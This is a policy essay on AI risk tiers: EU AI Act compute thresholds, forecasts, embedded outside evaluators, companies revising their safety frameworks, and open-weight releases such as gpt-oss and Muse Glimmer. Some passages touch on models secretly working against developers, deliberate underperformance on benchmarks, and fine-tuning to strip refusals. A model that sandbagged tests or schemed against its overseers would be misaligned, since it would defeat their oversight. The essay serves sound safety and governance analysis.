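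In October Anthropic gave a team of six METR researchers employee-level access. Most of the security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed this. One of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, warned that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. He is probably right if METR tries to oversee everything. Six people could do much more if they concentrated on one decision, such as whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

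The companies and evaluators also had to settle who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Results that help determine a model's tier may also reveal how the model works, so companies and evaluators could easily disagree about what is confidential.

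On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come mainly from the long extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
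| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader second assessment depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

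Apollo's team alone will have about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told the team, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

Critics think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other people,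 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is true, colleagues who doubt a classification now have more reason to keep their doubts private.

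For risk tiers, the scope of the assessments matters even more than these restrictions. All four cover how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None checks whether OpenAI was right to rate a model High rather than Critical in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, and thezvi points out that none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

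## How are tiers revised as models and tests change?

GPT-6 Astra became a Critical model on 1 September 2026 because OpenAI had learned more about it, while the definition of Critical stayed the same. A regulator can also move a tier's boundary. If the EU raised its presumption threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, many models would leave the tier without having changed. And whoever runs a scheme can redefine what a tier measures. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher and began asking whether AI had doubled the pace of research.

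Outsiders can easily confuse these changes, since each can change which duties apply to a model. But moving a tier's boundary can take a model out of the tier without making it any less dangerous.

### A fixed number and a moving definition

The AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise. The 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission or the legislature changes it.

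Better algorithms weaken the link between the two. Suppose training methods improve threefold a year, so that each year the same ability takes a third of the compute. After two years, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

If methods improve sixfold a year, it takes

10^25 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

At the sixfold rate, reaching that ability would take less than 10^23 FLOP after about 2.6 years, which is the compute figure in the Commission's rough criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

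Heim and Koessler put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, which would take the frontier from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, a regulator that started with a threshold of 10^25 would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period to keep it at the same level of ability, or raise it to 1.6 × 10^26 to keep it at the frontier. Those two thresholds differ by a factor of 144.

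The text of the Act favours raising the threshold. Under Article 51(3), thresholds should "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler argue that the Act's definition refers to a changing set of models, because legislators would have named a date if they had meant the frontier at a particular time. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission similarly describes updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models.

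The argument for lowering the threshold is that a model that could help someone attack a hospital in 2024 can still do so after better models appear. Heim and Koessler accept this, but they think the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because defenders can use AI too and society may get better at coping with attacks. Researchers may also find that models above the threshold are less risky than they feared, which would be a reason to raise it.

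Heim and Koessler also criticise the Act's reasons for an update, which include "increased hardware efficiency". Better hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 operations, but it doesn't make a model trained with that many operations more capable.

### Who can move the threshold?

The European Commission lists the threshold among the few parts of the Act that it can amend on its own, by delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt these acts "when necessary", so it has a duty to update the threshold but no deadline.

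The Commission could also change which models are in the tier without changing the 10^25 threshold. In its guidelines, it lists the kinds of compute that a provider can leave out of its total and warns that the list may change as technology evolves. If the Commission decided that a distilled model's total had to include part of its parent's compute, some small models would exceed the threshold. Neither Parliament nor the Council could veto new guidelines, although a court could reject the Commission's interpretation.

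*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, the leading French developer, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 to train Mistral Large 2. By these estimates, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would exclude both, along with OpenAI's GPT-4.

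Support for a revision also comes from people with no local company to protect. Bertuzzi reports that Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who favor one. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to handle the question separately from its wider simplification of digital rules. In line with that preference, the Digital Omnibus did not change the figure.

Waiting to change the threshold can be reasonable because companies plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply to the resulting model. If the threshold changed every few months, some companies would pay for compliance they didn't need, and others would enter the tier with little warning. But a threshold that never changes will cover more models each year.

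### How many models are above it?

Nobody appears to have published a full count for late 2026. Epoch AI's list of 33 models dates from mid-2025, so a forecast is the best guide to the current number.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first project how much compute the world will use for AI. Past data on training suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a detailed forecast of chip supply and investment suggested 3.4 times. They give the second figure three times the weight of the first:

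(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1.

They then assume that 40% of this compute goes to training models for release, falling to 30% in 2027, and divide it among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They run this calculation a thousand times with varying assumptions and report the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
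|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The method reproduces the number of large models in 2020–2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning built it with data from those years. For the end of 2024, it gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 24 Epoch had found. This result is more persuasive, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

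These figures aren't a direct count of the models the AI Office must supervise. Some of the models will never be on sale in the EU. But the underlying database includes only notable models, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model heavily enough to become its provider.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result for the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, forecasting about 30 models above it by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls, and rises to 528 if investors fund a trillion-dollar computing cluster and many companies keep up with the leader. The two forecasts share a database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both still suggest that the EU will have to supervise far more models or raise the threshold.

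### Linking the threshold to the largest model

The table's last column is for a threshold that adjusts automatically. A regulator would find the largest model trained so far, say every three months, and apply the rules to new models with at least a tenth of its compute. This would cover about 15 new models a year throughout the forecast. By comparison, the medians imply about 48 new models above the fixed 10^25 threshold in 2028.

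For example, the largest model on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure would be above it. One of these is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023. It would remain above the threshold even though several better, newer models would fall below it.

A moving threshold has two further problems. Developers often keep their compute secret, so a company couldn't calculate the threshold itself and would depend on the regulator to announce it. One developer could also release its rivals from their duties by training a much larger model. If somebody trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 would escape the presumption however dangerous it was. Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust even an automatic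 threshold, which seems essential.

### Adding benchmarks and reach

The Commission can also supplement compute with benchmarks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the external studies that the JRC published in 2025, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework for identifying high-impact capabilities that combines tests of ability with tests of safety.

If the Commission required a model to meet both triggers to enter the tier, a provider could keep its model out by training it to do well on the safety tests. That would conflict with the Commission's position that safeguards don't remove a model from the tier. The safety tests would be more useful as an alternative trigger, for models that are dangerous but not among the most capable.

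Benchmarks can also go out of date faster than a compute threshold. If the Commission set a passing score of 80%, every good model might reach it within a year. It could instead compare each model with the top-scoring one, but that stops working once most models score close to 100%. Heim and Koessler add that a company can choose favourable tests or make a model underperform, and that it can't test a model's capabilities before the model exists. They would therefore use benchmarks alongside the compute threshold rather than in place of it.

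*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, on the theory that a bias does more damage in a widely used model. This measure could catch a model that a compute criterion misses, but the number of users is unknown before release.

### Can a model leave once the frontier has passed it?

A model that entered the EU tier by presumption has no clear way to leave it when newer models surpass it. Its total compute can only increase, and its provider can't rebut the presumption or request reassessment at that stage.

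The provider's best argument is that Article 51 puts a model in the tier if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and an overtaken model no longer does. The presumption is only a substitute for direct evidence of those capabilities. On this reading, the model left the tier when more advanced models overtook it, and the provider could argue this if the Commission tried to fine it.

A court might rule that Article 52 gives providers one occasion to contest the presumption, and that a model stays in the tier until someone decides otherwise. The European Commission's guidelines describe how an accepted rebuttal removes a model but mention no automatic exit. The provider's reading, that a model can leave the tier without a decision, fits the purpose of the definition better. Still, a company that stopped complying on its own judgement would be taking a large risk.

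A higher threshold would solve the problem for many older models. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That model would stay in the tier only if it still matched the most advanced models or the Commission designated it.

Until then, the duties may become lighter. The guidelines require providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, but say the measures should be proportionate to those risks. An old model with few users and no dangerous abilities should need much less work than a new flagship model.

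The lack of an exit also adds to the AI Office's workload. The forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is cumulative, so it includes models from 2023 that would no longer be advanced by then. If overtaken models could leave the tier, the AI Office could concentrate on the few dozen near the frontier.

### When companies rewrite their own thresholds

A company can change its framework without a delegated act. Outsiders can learn a lot about the change by asking whether the old rule was about to work against the company's interests. If so, the company's reasons may still be good, but they deserve more suspicion. Otherwise, better evidence is a plausible explanation for the change.

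Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. It had recently finished one round of tests three days late, so the old rule was inconvenient but hardly blocking a release. Anthropic said the short interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Its review at the time had found weaknesses in the tests, which supports that explanation.

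A change in May 2025 looks worse because of its timing. Anthropic had published its ASL-3 security standard well in advance, but about a week before first applying the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the standard so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. The narrower standard may be more realistic, since such insiders are very hard to stop.

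Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, loosened Anthropic's commitments by dropping the earlier pledge to pause, mainly because Anthropic didn't want to stop while less careful rivals continued. That argument rests on competition, not on any new finding that the models were safer than Anthropic had thought, and Anthropic could have made much the same argument in 2023. By February 2026, however, its doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 in biology and automated research had brought it much closer to having to pause. In Anthropic's defence, competition had become fiercer since 2023, governments still hadn't imposed common limits, and a pledge meant as an example to others made less sense if nobody followed it.

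The same version replaced the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had better evidence for this change, because its tests could no longer show that a model was below the old threshold. But the new threshold was also harder to reach. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the new threshold, less than nine months after adopting it. It would probably have had to act sooner under the old one.

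OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels from Low to Critical. The April 2025 revision dropped the lower two. This changed little in practice, because the demanding safeguards applied to the upper levels. The revision also removed persuasion from the tracked dangers, which mattered more. OpenAI said it would address it through its terms of use, limits on political campaigning and monitoring for misuse. These measures may work, but they don't include a threshold that can hold back a release.

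The revision also changed autonomy from a danger with its own levels to a research category. This seemingly minor change made one of OpenAI's later obligations much harder to check. OpenAI probably didn't foresee how much would depend on it ten months later, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Another clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. Publishing these conditions in advance is more honest than rewriting a rule on the day it applies, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

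The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to rewrite its framework again. The attack happened during testing, when the framework requires safeguards only for models rated Critical. A model rated High could therefore harm people outside the company before most of its safeguards were required. That is a good reason to change the framework, and it suggests the rules should be stricter. Outsiders can't judge the changes until OpenAI publishes the new text.

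### What should prompt a retest?

A model can become more capable after its developer has classified it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and new tools then improve it as much as five times the compute would have. It now performs like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but its official compute total has barely changed, so the EU presumption doesn't apply.

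The European Commission expects continuous assessment of models already in the tier, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must update its Model Report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power while the model runs. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

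New tools are easy to overlook because they don't change the model's weights. But a model that is harmless when it can only answer questions may be dangerous with a web browser and a company's passwords. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result on one task when it ran with Anthropic's experimental software, and any customer could build similar software. A developer can't retest for every customer's setup, but it can retest when it releases a major new tool.

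Incidents can also show that an earlier assessment was wrong. Under the guidelines, providers must report serious incidents, including cyberattacks involving the model and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. An incident can't move a model up in the EU, because there is no class above systemic risk. Under a company framework, an incident can move a model up only if there is a tier for that kind of danger. For example, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk in September 2026, but no model crossed a threshold.

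Better tests are another reason to reassess an old model. If a new method of prompting reveals an ability in this year's model, last year's may have it too. Developers have little commercial reason to check, because retesting costs money and can't lower a model's tier unless the model was placed there as a precaution. Under the Code, new evidence that earlier tests were unreliable is grounds for updating a Model Report, which gives the AI Office a basis for asking developers to check.

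### Forecasts and scheduled reviews

The Code of Practice also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability for each, and must explain its assumptions. Signatories discussed these forecasts in March 2026.

Suppose a provider's next hacking tier begins when a model can complete tasks that would take an expert 96 hours, and its best model can complete 12-hour tasks. Reaching the tier requires an eightfold increase in task length, or three doublings. If task length doubles every four months, the provider will reach the tier in a year. If the doubling time could be anywhere from three to seven months, reaching the tier could take 9 to 21 months.

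Even such a wide range is useful. Security for a model's weights can take many months to build, so a provider that might reach the tier in nine months should start at once. The AI Office can also compare the forecast with later events. If a provider predicted 2028 and crossed the tier in 2027, the office can ask whether its safeguards were ready. But a provider that predicts a late date has less to prepare and a better excuse if it isn't ready, so the office should pay most attention to the assumptions behind the forecast.

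California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider every year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers still fit the technology. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP will rise from 24 at the end of 2026 to 81 two years later, so the department will soon face the same question as the Commission.

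The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definitions. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but it has no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

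## What changes when a model's weights are published?

OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before it had decided the model's tier, because it controlled every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer do this. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model and can train it further to remove its safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after such a release.

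Raising the tier of a published model can add to its provider's duties but hardly affects who can use it. The classification before release has to cover both the model itself and what a skilled attacker could turn it into. It also has to remain valid for years as training methods and tools improve.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one runs on a single high-end processor and the smaller one on a computer with 16 GB of memory. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying, before the release, to make the larger model as dangerous as they could through what they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, but that figure means little once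 somebody can train the refusals away.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods to remove the model's refusals and try to improve its biology and hacking skills. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the High level there and extra training was unlikely to close the gap. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions.

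Wallace and colleagues had to test whether the fine-tuned model reached the High level and whether publishing it would give the public much more biological ability than existing open models did. To decide the first, they relied heavily on a comparison with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
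| Long answers about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of 20% | The released version scored about 0% because it refused |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point above o3 in the research paper, below it in the model card | Consensus of experts: 80% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 | Median expert: 42%, which no model reached |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3 | Strong expert (80th percentile): 36.4%, which no model reached |
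| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About level with o3 on average | 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | 3 points below o3 | |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0% | o3 also scored 0% |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

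The hacking result depends on how many times an attacker can try. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

### What the outside reviewers changed

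OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones.

Some of these changes made the test harder to pass by accident. OpenAI trained the model on more examples of faulty laboratory protocols, the model's weakest area. It added the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers the model couldn't have seen online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also tried better software around the model in the hacking tests and separated refusals from genuine failures.

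OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to measure what an attacker could do by using a closed model for the tasks it doesn't refuse and an open model for the rest. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins, so the exercise would reveal little. That is fair for those questions, but it leaves the risk unmeasured. An open model that is worse than o3 at everything could still help an attacker with the few steps o3 refuses.

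Wallace and colleagues list other limits. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. An attacker might also put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. That filtering roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without it. This is discouraging, because filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that might still work after a model's weights are published.

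They also warn against looking only at what each release adds. If every new open model is allowed to score three points above the best existing one, ten releases can add 30 points, though none of them looks significant alone. A developer therefore has to compare its model with a fixed danger level as well as with its rivals.

It is hard to know how much doubt OpenAI would have tolerated. Nineteen days earlier, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, and released it with extra safeguards. For an open model, a precautionary High rating would in practice have meant not publishing, since an attacker could remove most of those safeguards. A developer gives up much more by being cautious with an open model, so it has a stronger incentive to conclude that a dangerous ability is absent.

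### Open releases in 2026

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a good home computer. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces Meta's model card. In it, Meta writes that Glimmer isn't "Frontier AI" under the company's own framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the hosted model Meta distilled it from. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three of the company's risk areas.

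Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. Glimmer scored 37% on a virology test, against 48% for Kimi K3, a larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Meta inferred the cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from Muse Spark's. That inference is reasonable for the model as released, but weaker for a version that someone has trained for hacking, which might outperform Muse Spark at it. The card describes no worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's.

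Meta's larger models pose a harder problem. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) says the company couldn't rule out that, without mitigations, the model was "high risk" in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Meta released it because several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. A month later, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, Meta can't cite safeguards that work only on its own servers to justify publishing the weights. It would need evidence that the model stays below the high-risk threshold without them.

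It is unclear whether Z.ai, a Chinese developer, assigned its open model GLM-5.3 to any risk tier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models in cybersecurity, about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. At that lag, open models would have matched that model around August or September, so people may already be able to download a model that OpenAI would rate High. A benchmark index can't establish this, but it is a good reason to test GLM-5.3 for dangerous abilities.

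### What EU law requires of an open model

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from three duties. The European Commission lists them as keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

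The exemptions depend on the licence, which must let anyone use, modify and share the model without paying. Licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users don't qualify. Providers may still verify who downloads a model, and may forbid especially dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

A model in the systemic-risk tier loses all three exemptions, however open its licence. Gpt-oss-120b is probably outside the tier. OpenAI reports 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, which at 50% utilisation gives

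2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Muse Glimmer would need more than 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP by the architecture-based formula, and Meta doesn't have to count the compute used to train Muse Spark. The Commission would probably have to designate either model to bring it into the tier.

If it did so after publication, the provider could still meet some of the heavier duties:

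- **Testing.** The provider can fine-tune its own model as an attacker would, and repeat the exercise when better methods appear.
- **Reducing risk.** It can publish a safer version and filters to run alongside it, but nobody has to use them. It keeps full control only over the copies it hosts.
- **Reporting incidents.** It can't see how people use their own copies, so it depends on reports from users, security firms and hosting platforms.
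- **Cybersecurity.** It can protect its computers and unpublished models. Guarding the published weights against theft no longer serves any purpose.
- **Withdrawal.** The European Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market. The provider can then remove its downloads and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, while existing copies stay in use.

The Commission expects measures against systemic risk to be effective. If a published model is dangerous, its provider may have no effective measure left, so in practice the provider has to comply before publication.

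A company that modifies an open model can become its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that is about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less compute, so someone who makes a model more dangerous this way would normally stay below the threshold. The Commission could still treat them as a provider, because the threshold is only indicative.

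A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the Commission regards the second company as the provider. That company could then have to document and assess a model whose training records it has never seen.

### How quickly open models catch up

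Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It measured the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

Other estimates are longer or less precise. The newsletter Interconnects estimates a lag of three to seven months for the period since DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025. It cautions that such comparisons run every model in the same simple setup rather than with the software it was trained to use. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If so, the true lag may be closer to eight months.

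Suppose the Commission designates a hosted model on 1 March because the model can help with serious cyberattacks. If open models lag hosted ones by four months, an open model of similar ability appears around 1 July. If the lag is eight months, it appears around 1 November. The hosted model's provider can't request a reassessment until 1 September.

If regulators place open models in too low a tier, the lag is the time they have to correct the mistake. Astra came out in early September 2026, and open models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so one could match Astra in that area in March or April 2027. The Commission would have to identify the likely developers and examine their models before then. It couldn't rely on changing the Act's threshold, because review by Parliament and the Council could take most of that time.

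The harm from setting a tier too high depends on how people get the model. The provider of a hosted model may face unnecessary costs for at least six months and lose customers who dislike its restrictions to an open rival with weaker safeguards. If the weights are already public, users would notice little, but the provider might decide not to publish the next version. A developer that holds back weights unnecessarily can still publish them later, though its model may be outdated after six months. That is a real commercial loss, but it is easier to recover from than the release of a dangerous model. Doubt should therefore count more toward a higher tier before publication than it does for a hosted model.

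### Should developers release open models in stages?

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own service, perhaps only to vetted customers, and publishes the weights some months later if nothing serious goes wrong. Security teams can use the model to fix flaws before attackers can download it. The developer also learns from real use and can still raise the tier. METR, for example, relied partly on a few weeks of public use to judge the risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

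The waiting period isn't enough by itself. Filters on the hosted version block many dangerous requests, so if a few months pass without incident, the developer learns little about what the model could do without those filters. The developer would still need to run worst-case fine-tuning tests like those for gpt-oss.

The main objection is that staged release favours incumbents. A large company already has the processors and staff to host a model and monitor its users, while a university group may not. Waiting also hurts an open developer most when models go out of date within months. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a related complaint that American "restrictions" benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). If American developers wait and Chinese ones don't, users who want open weights will choose a Chinese model.

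Meta has an interest in this argument because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed. It is also an incumbent and could easily afford a hosted stage, as it already runs Muse Spark that way. Zuckerberg's own proposals would allow some outside scrutiny before release. According to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), he wants developers to share intermediate versions of their models with the government during training, and he is giving Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases.

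The objection is convincing against a waiting period for every open model, but much weaker against one that covers only models their developers can't place below a dangerous threshold. Under that narrower rule, gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer wouldn't have had to wait, based on their developers' own findings, but Muse Spark 1.1 would. Few small developers train models that powerful today. For those that do, a public body or a cloud company could host the model during the first stage, which would remove much of the incumbents' advantage.
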